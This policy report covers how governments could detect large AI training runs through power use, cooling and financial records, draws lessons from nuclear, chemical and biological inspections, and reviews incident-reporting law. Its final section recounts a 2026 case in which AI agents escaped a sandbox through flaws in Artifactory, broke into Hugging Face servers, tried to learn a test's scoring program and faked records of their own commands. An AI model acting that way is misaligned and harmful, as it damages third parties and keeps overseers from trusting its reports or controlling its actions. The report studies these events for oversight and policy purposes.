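Data centres are visible because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the building has to get rid of. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With the rest of the server and the cooling, the total comes to between 1 and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, judging by the figures in Koopmanschap and Barten and in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The power of a site is this figure multiplied by the number of chips:

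| H100 chips | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Does it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Yes, and so do its power lines |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hardly, as hospitals and hotels have the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1–0.13 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | No |

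Rubin chips would roughly double these figures, to 250 megawatts for the largest site, but that site is easy to see at either power level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that public satellite images already show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters, which need comparable amounts of power.

Cooling equipment often reveals a site of 10,000 chips, because such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey that found cooling towers at only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres, against 43 per cent of larger ones. They also report that the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller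 ones. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Still, 10 megawatts is a useful reference point, and newer chips make sites of that size worrying. Such a site can hold about 4,000 Rubin chips, which need about six months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the US threshold, with 16-bit numbers and six weeks with 8-bit numbers. A site at the limit of what this software could find can therefore already reach the threshold, and each more efficient generation of chips will let it do so faster.

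Electricity records can help confirm what satellites suggest. Utilities know which customers draw a large, steady load, and grid operators hear about large new connections years in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. A group of governments could realistically check all of them, along with the smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines that have similar loads. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

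To use these records routinely, a government needs a law that obliges utilities or data centres to provide them. Malaysia is moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the United States, a law signed on 3 December requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own supply, according to Neenan's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026). Federal regulators should learn of new sites from those plans, but utilities will have less to report about sites that generate their own power.

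### Intelligence and financial records

Building a data centre involves many people besides the developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components, so their suppliers' records could lead inspectors to a hidden site, as could news reports or workers' social media posts. Smaller projects employ fewer people and leave fewer such traces.

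Spies and intercepted communications can also help find training runs, but the technical signs of training are hard to detect from a distance. The heavy traffic between chips stays on the data centre's internal network, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and the traffic that passes over the internet is modest and intermittent. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

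Banks hold records of payments for chips, and many countries already require them to report suspicious transactions. These reports may help officials catch smugglers who buy through shell companies. However, a bank would have no reason to report a well-known company that lawfully buys chips with its own money. To find such a company's undeclared training runs through financial records, officials would need a legal power to demand its accounts, so that they could compare its spending on chips with the training it has declared.

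People involved in smuggling may be the best source of information about it. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needs House approval. It rewards only reports of export violations, so it would not pay someone who reported an undeclared training run on lawfully bought chips.

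Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so others in the field might notice if many of them suddenly moved to a secret programme. Watching for such moves would be more useful for finding a national programme than for finding a small group repeating others' published work.

### Telling training from other work

Suppose a government has found a data centre with 50,000 chips. The building looks the same whether the chips are training a model, processing customers' queries or running scientific simulations. A large site may well do several of these at once.

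Ordinary electricity data provide a hint that a training run is under way. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that a run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so in hourly figures it looks like a steady industrial load. Within seconds, however, the load can fall to 20 to 25 per cent of its maximum and recover just as fast. Power use for answering customers varies more randomly because it depends on when requests arrive.

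Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a more precise sign of training, a rise and fall in the whole site's power about once a second. This happens because all the chips calculate at once, then exchange results, then calculate again, and they draw more power while calculating. The rhythm drifts, for instance when one slow chip holds up the rest, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of samples from sites that were mostly serving customers.

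A day has 288 such samples, so at that rate an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. When the researchers combined the samples from a whole day, only 3 of 2,000 innocent sites triggered an alarm. The meter has to take at least two readings per second, far more than a utility needs for billing. A government would have to install its own meters and need a legal right to do so.

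These results come entirely from simulated data, because data-centre owners keep detailed power measurements private. The method also identifies training only by a rhythm in power use, and some ordinary jobs, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm. The approach is promising, but those error rates aren't reliable until someone tests it at a real data centre.

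Tests on real hardware have so far been much smaller. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models new to their software. Owners cannot falsify an outside sensor's readings as easily as those of the chip's built-in counters. But inspectors would have to attach the sensor to the power cables inside a server, and few owners will allow that unless the law requires it.

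Even a correct alarm shows only that some training is happening. Many companies adjust existing models or train small ones every day, and no current law requires them to report it. The number of chips sets an upper limit on the size of the run, and if that limit is above the threshold, officials have reason to ask for the developer's records. Belfield describes another check, in which auditors send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The check doesn't reveal what that work is, but it only covers chips the auditors already know about.

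### Training spread over several sites

All these methods work best when a training run takes place in one large building. Developers have preferred this because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and fast connections over long distances are expensive. Researchers are working on ways to train with less communication. If they succeed for the largest models, developers could split a training run across several sites, each too small to stand out.

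Cloud records could still help in that case. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites earlier work which found that authorities can detect training split across several providers if each provider can tell what kind of work its machines are doing. Somebody must also compare the providers' reports, and no such arrangement exists for domestic customers in the United States.

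Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for unusual transfers between sites, or monitoring smaller clusters. Monitoring smaller clusters would be the most thorough option, but its cost rises quickly as the monitoring threshold falls. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, lowering the threshold from 10,000 H100s to 1,000 would increase the number of data centres to monitor from at most about 1,300 to possibly as many as 30,000.

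## How inspectors find hidden nuclear, chemical and biological work

Governments have spent more than half a century looking for weapons work that others wanted to hide. Inspectors have usually been good at checking what a country declared, but most hidden programmes came to light through defectors, spies, exiles or the fall of a government. Inspectors then worked out the details.

### Counting nuclear material

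The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declaration. These checks are known as safeguards, and they rest mainly on bookkeeping. Each plant records what comes in and goes out, and at the end of a set period inspectors compare the records with a measured stock:

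material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between the material recorded and the material measured is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5 per cent, a gap of up to 40 kg could mean either theft or measurement error. Inspectors therefore test whether the gap is larger than measurement error would explain. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, and the chance of catching a real loss at 90 per cent where it wanted high confidence. Seals and cameras help detect losses that bookkeeping cannot.

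The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters. It uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched once the share reaches 20 per cent.

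How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Standard goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
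| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Under these goals, someone who took plutonium metal could finish making it into bomb parts about three weeks before the IAEA aimed to notice. The goals assume the thief has already built and tested everything else a bomb needs, so in most cases the IAEA would have more time.

Countries must also give the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. The EU's two-week rule for AI models allows much later notice.

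### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991 the IAEA applied these methods one facility at a time and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in a country. Iraq took advantage of this. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but saw little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by a member of the team that later investigated Iraq's nuclear programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* notes that Iraq carried out some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones under inspection.

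After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons-usable nuclear material and admit inspectors. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, they noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than such a factory would.

An Iraqi engineer who had fled the country then explained that Iraq had built calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. American analysts had discounted this because the United States had found calutrons slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Aerial photographs also showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first inspectors left. Veterans of the wartime American bomb project studied photographs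 of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets.

The second team looked for the magnets. Guards at a military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and the equipment was gone by the time they got in. They arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others chased the convoy by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment.

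Days later Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so Iraq had about forty, although it would still have had to enrich the uranium. In September, inspectors acting on intelligence seized documents in Baghdad that described work on the bomb itself. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days to try to get the documents back.

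Bookkeeping played almost no part in this. The inspectors needed to know where to look, and they needed an unusual right to go there, which Iraq had granted only after losing a war.

### Wider access, and its limits in Iran and Syria

The IAEA responded by collecting more kinds of evidence. Its existing agreements already allowed it to use satellite images and take environmental samples, such as dust that might contain traces of uranium. It needed countries' consent for broader access, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that a country that accepts the agreement must provide information about every part of its nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and give inspectors access to it. By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 countries, according to the IAEA. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, has suggested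 that countries should also have to report trade in equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and that those caught breaking the rules probably need stricter inspection.

Even with these powers, inspectors find it hard to establish that a country is hiding nothing. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. The IAEA concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it concluded only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use. It did not have enough evidence to rule out hidden material in those 61 countries, but that does not mean they had any.

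Iran shows how much inspectors still depend on other people's information. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret sites at Natanz and Arak, according to NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012). Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on weapons policy, argued that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about Natanz and that the exiles were repeating a leak. Either way, inspectors learned of the site from outsiders. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another enrichment plant, Fordow. Inspectors visited it within about a month, but Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) says construction began between 2002 and 2004.

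Inspectors can also lose track of material they have already counted. They visited Iranian sites almost daily until Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. Iran then shut them out of its main facilities, and in November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. At 60 per cent enrichment, that uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The US government has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

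Inspectors could confirm that Syria had been secretly building a nuclear reactor only after its government changed. Israel bombed the nearly finished reactor in 2007. Syria denied any secret nuclear work, cleared the site and obstructed the investigation, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). Inspectors visited the ruins in June 2008 and took samples that contained particles of processed uranium, but these did not establish what the building had been. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations in 2011, but the obstruction continued. Before President Assad fell in 2024, Syria let inspectors take more samples, which also showed signs of uranium. The new government gave them full access. Murphy (2026) reported that by September 2026, nineteen years after the bombing, inspectors had confirmed that the building was a reactor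 and had found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly made into fuel. They also identified an undeclared fuel factory and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

A government that suspects an AI company on its own territory has much more power than the IAEA. It can ask a court for a warrant and send police to search the company, while the IAEA can only report a refusal to its board and the Security Council. But a warrant requires grounds for suspicion, and judging by Iraq's case, officials may not find them in the company's own declarations.

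### Chemical weapons and chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, the convention had 193 member countries in December 2025, and the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023.

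Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them. These thresholds range from 1 kg to 30 tonnes a year for most listed industrial chemicals, depending on how dangerous each one is. Inspectors then visit some of these plants. By June 2014 they had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. The society describes routine inspections as cooperative visits to verify declarations.

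The convention deals with undeclared work through challenge inspections. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country may not refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to stop it within 12 hours. As written, this power is stronger than any in the Additional Protocol.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Yet the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Syria has used chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018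 instead of bombing suspected Syrian sites. Governments may hold back because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser, or because a request could reveal what their spies know. Practical preparations have also suffered, and in May 2025, 51 countries had not yet named the airports or border crossings where inspectors could enter.

The OPCW has instead sent special missions with the host country's agreement, and these eventually helped in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and for a time governments thought its declared programme had been eliminated by 2016. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the former regime told officials about undeclared items at a hidden location (OPCW, 2026). Inspectors went there after Syria arranged security.

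The United States used a domestic register to protect its chemical plants from terrorists. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, companies that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA then identified the riskiest sites, required security plans and inspected them. Congress let CISA's authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a motion to take up the bill was blocked in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

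When the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expired, about 3,300 high-risk sites no longer had to follow them, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). CISA can no longer demand reports or carry out inspections under the programme and now offers voluntary help, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Laws and Regulations*. A register of such sites becomes less useful every month as companies open new sites and move their stocks. The American AI reporting order of 2023 also depended on a law with an expiry date.

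### Biological work

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation of tens of thousands of people that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not disprove this because they had no right to visit.

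Western suspicions of a secret Soviet biological weapons programme were later proved right (EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, 2016). The best early evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s, partly over access to Russian military sites. Despite its size, the programme had stayed largely hidden because its laboratories and fermentation tanks looked much like those of a drug company.

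In the United States, laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they possess certain dangerous organisms and toxins. Staff with access undergo security checks, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. Officials can inspect the laboratory and withdraw its registration.

The register is useful for known dangers such as anthrax or Ebola virus, but a laboratory that works only with unlisted organisms does not have to register, even if it makes one of them more dangerous. Officials can add to the list, but they may do so late. They added hybrids of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19 only in November 2021, almost two years into the pandemic. Compute thresholds miss small but dangerous AI models in much the same way.

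### How AI compares

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Some ingredients, though many are common in industry | None, once someone has a living sample | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Measurable danger quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Varies by chemical | None, because organisms multiply | FLOP, a rough and shifting guide |
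| Traces left behind | Radioactive particles that can last for years | Residues in soil and equipment | Few, and often similar to those of lawful work | Heat and power use during the work, then mostly digital records |
| Number of sites | Over 1,400 facilities visited by the IAEA in a year | Over 5,000 declared industrial sites | Unknown, since many ordinary laboratories could do it | Up to 1,300 data centres above 10 megawatts, and up to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts |
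| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Each batch needs new ingredients | Easy, by growing more | Hard for chips, very easy for model weights |
| Dual use | Power, research and medicine | Most of the chemical industry | Medicine and research | Almost every use of AI |

Chips resemble fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. A large project needs many of them, few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. Large data centres are also few enough to inspect. The IAEA spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, an average of about ten per facility. An inspectorate of similar size could cover every data centre above 10 megawatts.

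Inspectors could even keep accounts of computing in the way that the IAEA does for plutonium:

unaccounted computing = what the chips could have done − the work that the operator can document

The difficulty is again measurement error. If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents ran at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a 30-day month. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 6 per cent of that. Epoch AI's estimate of the company's computing power was uncertain by more than a quarter, so an outsider could not detect such a run by subtracting known uses from the estimated total. Inspectors would need the company's logs and a way to check that nobody had altered them.

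Inspectors would also have to check often. If we treat 10^26 FLOP as a significant quantity and follow the IAEA's reasoning, the time allowed for detection should be about as long as a training run of that size takes. With 16-bit numbers, 10,000 Rubin chips would take ten weeks, so regular visits could be enough. A site with 100,000 chips would take a week, or less than two days with 8-bit numbers. Monthly visits would therefore be too infrequent at the largest sites, and governments would need meters or logs that report continuously.

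The comparison with fissile material fails once training ends, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes, which nobody can do with plutonium. The model is then more like a virus, which a laboratory can grow from a small sample, and officials can no longer find out who has it by counting chips. The evidence also disappears faster. Inspectors in Syria could still find signs of uranium years after the work had stopped, whereas a data centre may show no sign of what was trained there once its owner has wiped the records.

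### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some people think that comparing AI to nuclear weapons misleads governments into believing that counting chips will keep them safe. The IAEA's "significant quantities", roughly the amounts of nuclear material needed for a bomb, were the same in 2022 as in 2001, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The computing needed for a given AI ability, however, falls to a third each year on the slowest estimate that Barnett cites. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell as fast, a bomb that takes 8 kg today would take about 33 grams in five years, and no inspectorate could keep track of such small amounts.

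Belfield, who proposes an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, accepts part of this. He assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and says the case for the agency would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have improved quickly since then, but the largest training runs have also kept growing. Belfield expects these runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if past trends continue, so a government would have five to ten very large companies to watch.

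His argument is convincing for the first developer to reach a new ability, who will probably need an enormous number of chips. It is much weaker for those who repeat the work two years later with a fraction of the computing. A regime based on chips could therefore give governments early warning and some time to prepare, but it could not keep an ability rare for decades, the way controls on fissile material have helped keep nuclear weapons rare.

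Another objection is that full IAEA safeguards apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. The most advanced AI projects are in the United States and China, two of those five powers, and both would have strong reasons to keep inspectors away from military work. This is a serious obstacle to an international agreement, but it matters less for a government's oversight of its own companies, which needs no foreign inspectors.

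Belfield would also bar companies and countries that refuse oversight from buying the newest chips, as an incentive to cooperate. The incentive may work better for chips than for uranium in one respect, because a developer has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, while a country that has enough plutonium for a bomb can store it for thousands of years. But a company content to reproduce last year's models could keep using the chips it already has.

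## Learning what happens inside AI companies

A government can use chip records and inspections to find a large AI project, but not to learn what the model can do or how well the developer controls it. Most of that knowledge stays inside the company. To get it, officials can test models themselves, require companies to report incidents, rely on outside auditors, or hear from employees. When OpenAI's models broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, none of these channels gave the public or the state of California an early warning.

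### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Copies of both worked as agents, using software tools and taking many steps without human direction. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

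OpenAI meant to confine the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. But the agents could install software through a program called Artifactory, and they found flaws in it that let them escape the sandbox. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

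The same technical report gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Security staff, who took it offline, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board |
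| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

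Eight weeks passed between the first escape to the internet and OpenAI's announcement. It is less clear when officials found out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement. An OpenAI spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in September that OpenAI's written answers named no agency it had informed.

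### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI gave them a much broader set. They eventually covered about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

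They found that agents had put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands, although all the cases METR found were small trials. This is worrying for any kind of oversight, since investigators depend on those records. OpenAI's summary in July had not mentioned the falsification.

OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warning signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own computers on 19 July. METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI had investigated properly. OpenAI had blocked access to the internal model, so METR could not run it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work. METR said that OpenAI had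 removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted a removal.

There was also far too much material for three people to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the analysis, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and it acknowledged that this had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI deserves credit for giving it access, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have this worry because it would not need an invitation.

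The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. No AI safety agency in the United States had the power to demand any of this, or even to make OpenAI report what its staff had seen in May and June.

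Other officials had to use more general powers. The Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it gave OpenAI until 14 September to hand over all documents about the break-in, details of everyone who had trained the model, and the names of staff who had raised concerns. A Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. California's attorney general announced an investigation, according to Mission Local, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Such powers can produce a lot of evidence, but only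 months after an event, and only if officials have heard of it.

### Voluntary government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In 2024 the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack. But developers take part voluntarily, so the testers cannot insist on seeing a model that a developer does not want to share.

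Testing did give some warning before July. OpenAI (2026) cited work by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step hacking operations. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model, and pre-release testing will normally miss a model that the company does not plan to release. This gap is becoming more important, since employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have described unreleased models far more capable than the public ones. To close it, governments would have to link testing to internal use or to the end of a training run.

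A test's result also depends on how the tester sets up the model. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the computers it runs on. That rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. Officials who tested only the commercial version might therefore conclude that a model was safe while the developer's staff were using it in a far more dangerous form. Officials would also need to run many agents together for days, because the agents at OpenAI achieved things as a group that none could have achieved alone.

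### Incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

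These deadlines apply only if the event counts as an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of an incident, with four categories. Three apply only after harm has occurred, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

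A California emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. According to KQED, this is because the law excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. They think the hardest condition to meet is the increased risk of catastrophe, and their reading fits the law's wording better.

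Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR published evidence that agents had practised faking their records. This evidence bears directly on whether the agents deceived their developer, and it became public only because OpenAI had chosen to give METR access. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to demand the information before requiring anyone to report.

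The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would remove part of this problem:

| Law | Deadline | Must someone have been harmed? | Would it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Yes, except in cases of deception | No, according to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Yes, except in cases of deception | Doubtful, as the definition is the same |
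| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | No, if someone steals or tampers with the weights, if the developer loses control of the model, or in cases of deception | Probably, as a loss of control |

The bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI's reporting deadline could have fallen before or after the July attack on Hugging Face. The 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If that moment was 27 June, when staff traced the alert to the hacking test, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. If it was 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack. But OpenAI could have argued that it had only a contained security problem until 20 July, which would have made the report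 due on 23 July, two days after it told the public.

The Commerce Department could reduce this uncertainty by listing specific events that companies must report, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or gaining administrator access. Staff can recognise those events without deciding whether they have lost control of a model, but companies would file more reports, many of them trivial. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice at first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem.

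Support for a broader law has grown since the break-in. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to propose, by 16 November, how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

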